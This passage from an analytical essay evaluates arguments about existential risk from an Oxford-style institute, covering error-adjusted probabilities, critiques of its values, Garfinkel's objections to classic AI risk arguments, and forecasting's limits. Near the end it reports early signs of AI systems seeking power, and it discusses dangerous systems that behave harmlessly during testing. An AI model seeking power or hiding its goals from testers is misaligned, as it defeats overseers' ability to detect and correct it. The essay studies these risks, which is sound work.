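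*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that CERN's safety assessment is in error, and says this chance largely determines the upper limit on the risk. The risk would equal that limit only if every such error meant disaster.

The best remedy is to have several independent arguments. CERN's physicists had three for why its collider would not create dangerous black holes. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones on Earth. If they lost their charge, black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed certain dense stars, which astronomers still see. Someone who doubts the first argument can still rely on the other two. Few macrostrategy papers have independent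 arguments like these, because their arguments often share assumptions about technology and human motives.

This paper appeals to people who worry about exotic risks because its reasoning raises any extremely low estimate of risk. Ord and colleagues point out that it also lowers any extremely high one. If an argument implies a 99.9 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, but there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10 percent if it were, then the overall risk is about 82 percent.

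The same reasoning undermines claims about tiny reductions in risk. Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a project's supporters are mistaken and that it raises the risk by one in a billion, the expected increase is 10⁻¹², or 100 million times the promised reduction. The supporters might equally be mistaken in the other direction, so this is no reason to oppose the project, but nobody could know whether a change that small was a reduction at all.

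Ord and colleagues also considered whether the paper itself could be mistaken. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in the first example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Whose values and whose definitions?

*Democratising Risk* came out in December 2021 and listed the institute as one of Cremer's affiliations. She and Kemp call the dominant approach "techno-utopian". It combines utilitarianism, the belief that the far future matters most, and the hope that people will become something better than human. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They grant that a minority view may be correct, but think it risky to rely on one such view when the question concerns everyone.

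The values affect what counts as a disaster. By Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable civilization that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that absurd. Ord's definition refers only to humanity's "potential", without naming a particular future. He wants people to make the world safe first and decide later what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to something before knowing what it is.

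Critics also complain that the definitions of existential risk don't say how much potential humanity must lose, how permanent the loss must be, or how likely. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a danger and still disagree about whether it is existential. Journalists make this worse by reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

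Their most important criticism is that the approach favors dangers that make a good story. Climate scientists have a lot of data, which limits what they can claim, but nobody can rule out the stories about how AI might kill everyone, so AI ranks first. Looking for a single cause of extinction also misses disasters that need several causes. For example, spraying particles into the air to cool the planet might look fairly safe on its own, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

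Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of the ideal society. They also ask why controlling the order in which technologies are invented should be easier than banning some of them, and cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on using weather as a weapon.

The best reply to the criticism of the values is that much of the practical advice doesn't depend on them, since neither *Future Proof* nor the 2019 paper needs to appeal to the distant future. The criticism matters far more for claims that do, such as the claim that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Thorstad's models show that people can accept the values and still reject that claim.

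Cremer and Kemp are right that a vivid scenario shows at most that something could happen. But prioritizing risks with good data would have steered people away from AI in 2010, when there was little to measure. This only partly defends speculation, since a few successes don't show that it usually works. The institute also worried for years about nanotechnology, and Sandberg wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet realized the potential of atomically precise manufacturing.

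### Garfinkel on the classic AI arguments

Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a researcher at the institute when he gave a skeptical talk to effective altruists in London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018). He argued that even if AI will change the world, it doesn't follow that it is worth working on, because people may not be able to influence how the change goes. An Englishman in 1780 might have foreseen that industry would transform the world, but it is hard to think of anything he could have done that would foreseeably have made the world better today.

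Garfinkel then examined the argument in *Superintelligence* and in the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In the usual story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, someone gives it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal with disastrous results. Garfinkel pointed out that in machine learning, developers generally choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable as it trains. It can also learn things that nobody can write down precisely, such as how to recognize a face, so human preferences might not be uniquely hard to learn.

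He went further in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He criticised, among others, the argument that a powerful AI will probably be dangerous because most of its possible goals would make it so. By that reasoning, most airplanes should fly with a window open. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and only one has them all shut. Airplanes have closed windows because engineers choose designs that work. Similarly, whether an AI is dangerous depends on how developers select its goals, not on how many bad goals are possible.

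This is a good objection to counting designs, but it doesn't show that selection will succeed. An engineer can see an open window, but a developer has to infer a model's goals mostly from its behavior. If harmless and dangerous systems behave alike during testing, developers may not be able to tell them apart.

Garfinkel also told Lempel and colleagues that *Superintelligence* hardly discusses machine learning. He recalled only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning in its chapter on giving AI goals. He thought it suspicious that nobody could describe the supposed disaster concretely, the way people can describe a pandemic. The newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, but they often existed only as a few blog posts, and he was uncomfortable about moving millions of dollars and many careers on that basis.

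He also warned of "justification drift." If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, its members may have settled on the conclusion first. Reasons can also change because people replace bad arguments with better ones, so drift is only a warning sign. An online response, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, agreed that the field had no good critics, because qualified skeptics such as Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to spend time on.

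Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were far better areas to work in than most. He knew of no cause certain to improve the distant future, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the long term in mind.

### Can governments use the probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, object to basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government needs to justify its policies to those the policies burden, such as companies that want to release open models. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment, but they think none of these works for extinction by AI.

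Insurers can predict car accidents because there have been many similar drivers. There has never been an event like extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one, using well-understood physics, but no comparable theory describes how people will build AI or lose control of it. That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the participants tried to persuade each other about the chance of extinction by AI before 2100:

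| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is also little evidence that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent confident that the first would score better under a common scoring rule. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

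Critics also use the institute's self-criticism against it. Bostrom says that when an estimated probability is low, the chance that the assessment is mistaken often matters more than the estimate. The critics reply that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who tries to account for that chance has to guess. This is a fair objection to the final number, but it applies equally to confident claims that the risk is negligible.

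*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts let people keep track of who is usually right about AI progress. That helps with questions that will be answered in the next few years, but it doesn't solve the problem with extinction. A better reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A minister who leaves open models unrestricted is also acting on a view of how dangerous they are, even if she never states a number.

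Some policies make sense across much of the disagreement. Suppose a safety program would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With eight billion people, the experts' median of 3 percent gives an expected saving of 24 million lives, and the forecasters' 0.38 percent gives about 3 million. Either would justify a large budget. If the true risk were one in a million, the expected saving would be 800 lives and the budget should be much smaller. The case for a large budget therefore depends on ruling out very low probabilities, which a forecaster's record can't do.

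Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result in their economic model, where paying to reduce AI risk is worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions, even if the risk is low. They call the present underinvestment in AI safety alarming. But the model can't be used to determine which safety projects would work.

The error may also be lopsided. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that some of Ord's estimates, such as one in six, could be a hundred times too high but are too large to be a hundred times too low. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best way to produce such numbers, and says researchers often cite poor attempts when better ones exist.

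### Models, vocabulary and claims about the world

These criticisms don't apply equally to everything the institute wrote, because its papers make very different kinds of claims.

| Idea | Kind | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | Model | Verify the mathematics, then test people in experiments |
| Race model | Model | Verify the mathematics, then compare it with how developers behave |
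| Problems of unknown difficulty | Model | Compare it with how long past problems took to solve |
| Information hazard, crucial consideration | Vocabulary | Ask whether the terms help people notice things they would have missed |
| Classic AI risk argument | Claim about the world | Study real systems, though only up to their present abilities |
| Technological completion conjecture | Claim about the world | Hardly at all, because it has no deadline |
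| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Claim about the world | Only by inventing a black ball or running out of inventions |

The unilateralist's curse is the most trustworthy of these ideas, because anyone can verify the formula and experiments have since supported it. The race model's mathematics is just as easy to verify, but later models reached a different result about public information. The race model was still useful where it was probably wrong, because other researchers could see which assumption to change.

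Although vocabulary can't be false, it can mislead people who treat a label as a finding. Naming the vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### How the claims about AI have held up

The institute was right to take AI seriously early. Sandberg says most mainstream thinkers did not expect fast progress when the institute began, and he regards the advances of the 2010s and 2020s as a partial vindication. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. That forecast relied on the steady improvement of hardware and an uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does.

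The institute's later dates for human-level AI now look too cautious. In 2014 and 2015 Ord and his colleagues thought it was probably decades away, but by November 2026 the British prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself. AI researchers have also tended to give earlier dates in later surveys. Ord's advice to postpone most research on specific risks for a decade therefore left people less time than he had expected.

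AI has so far progressed more as Garfinkel described than through a sudden leap by one machine. Many companies have capable models, and weaker versions were in wide use for years before the current ones, which gave people a chance to see problems while they were still small. But Garfinkel also took seriously Drexler's suggestion that specialized systems might do most of the work, whereas the leading models are general-purpose. A sudden leap could still come if AI begins to automate its own development.

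Bostrom was right to fear a close AI race. OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its safety requirements in response to a less careful rival also fits the 2013 model. But the model does not predict that Anthropic would hold back its best system or that the heads of rival companies would call for slower development. It also has a single finish line, whereas companies release one system after another. And it leaves out governments, which can shut a system down, as the American government in effect did in June 2026.

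The evidence on openness is mixed. Open models have stayed close to the frontier, as Bostrom's argument would suggest, but no leading company has gained the long lead he wanted through secrecy. Nobody can say how large the gaps would be if the companies had never published their research.

The warnings about misuse were often right but early. OpenAI found little abuse of GPT-2, but by 2026 attackers had used AI to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, according to 80,000 Hours. The evidence on biology is weaker, since the mid-2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI on the core tasks. Nobody has used AI to cause anything near the devastation described in the 2019 paper.

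80,000 Hours also mentions early signs that AI systems might seek power. These signs make the classic argument more credible than when its supporters had only thought experiments, but they don't show that such systems would succeed or that the result would be permanent.

Humanity's survival so far provides very little evidence about these larger claims. If AI had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year since *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the chance of surviving the 12 years to 2026 would still have been about 89 percent. And as Tegmark and Bostrom noticed about the collider, people who ask whether they have survived will always find that they have, however high the risk was.
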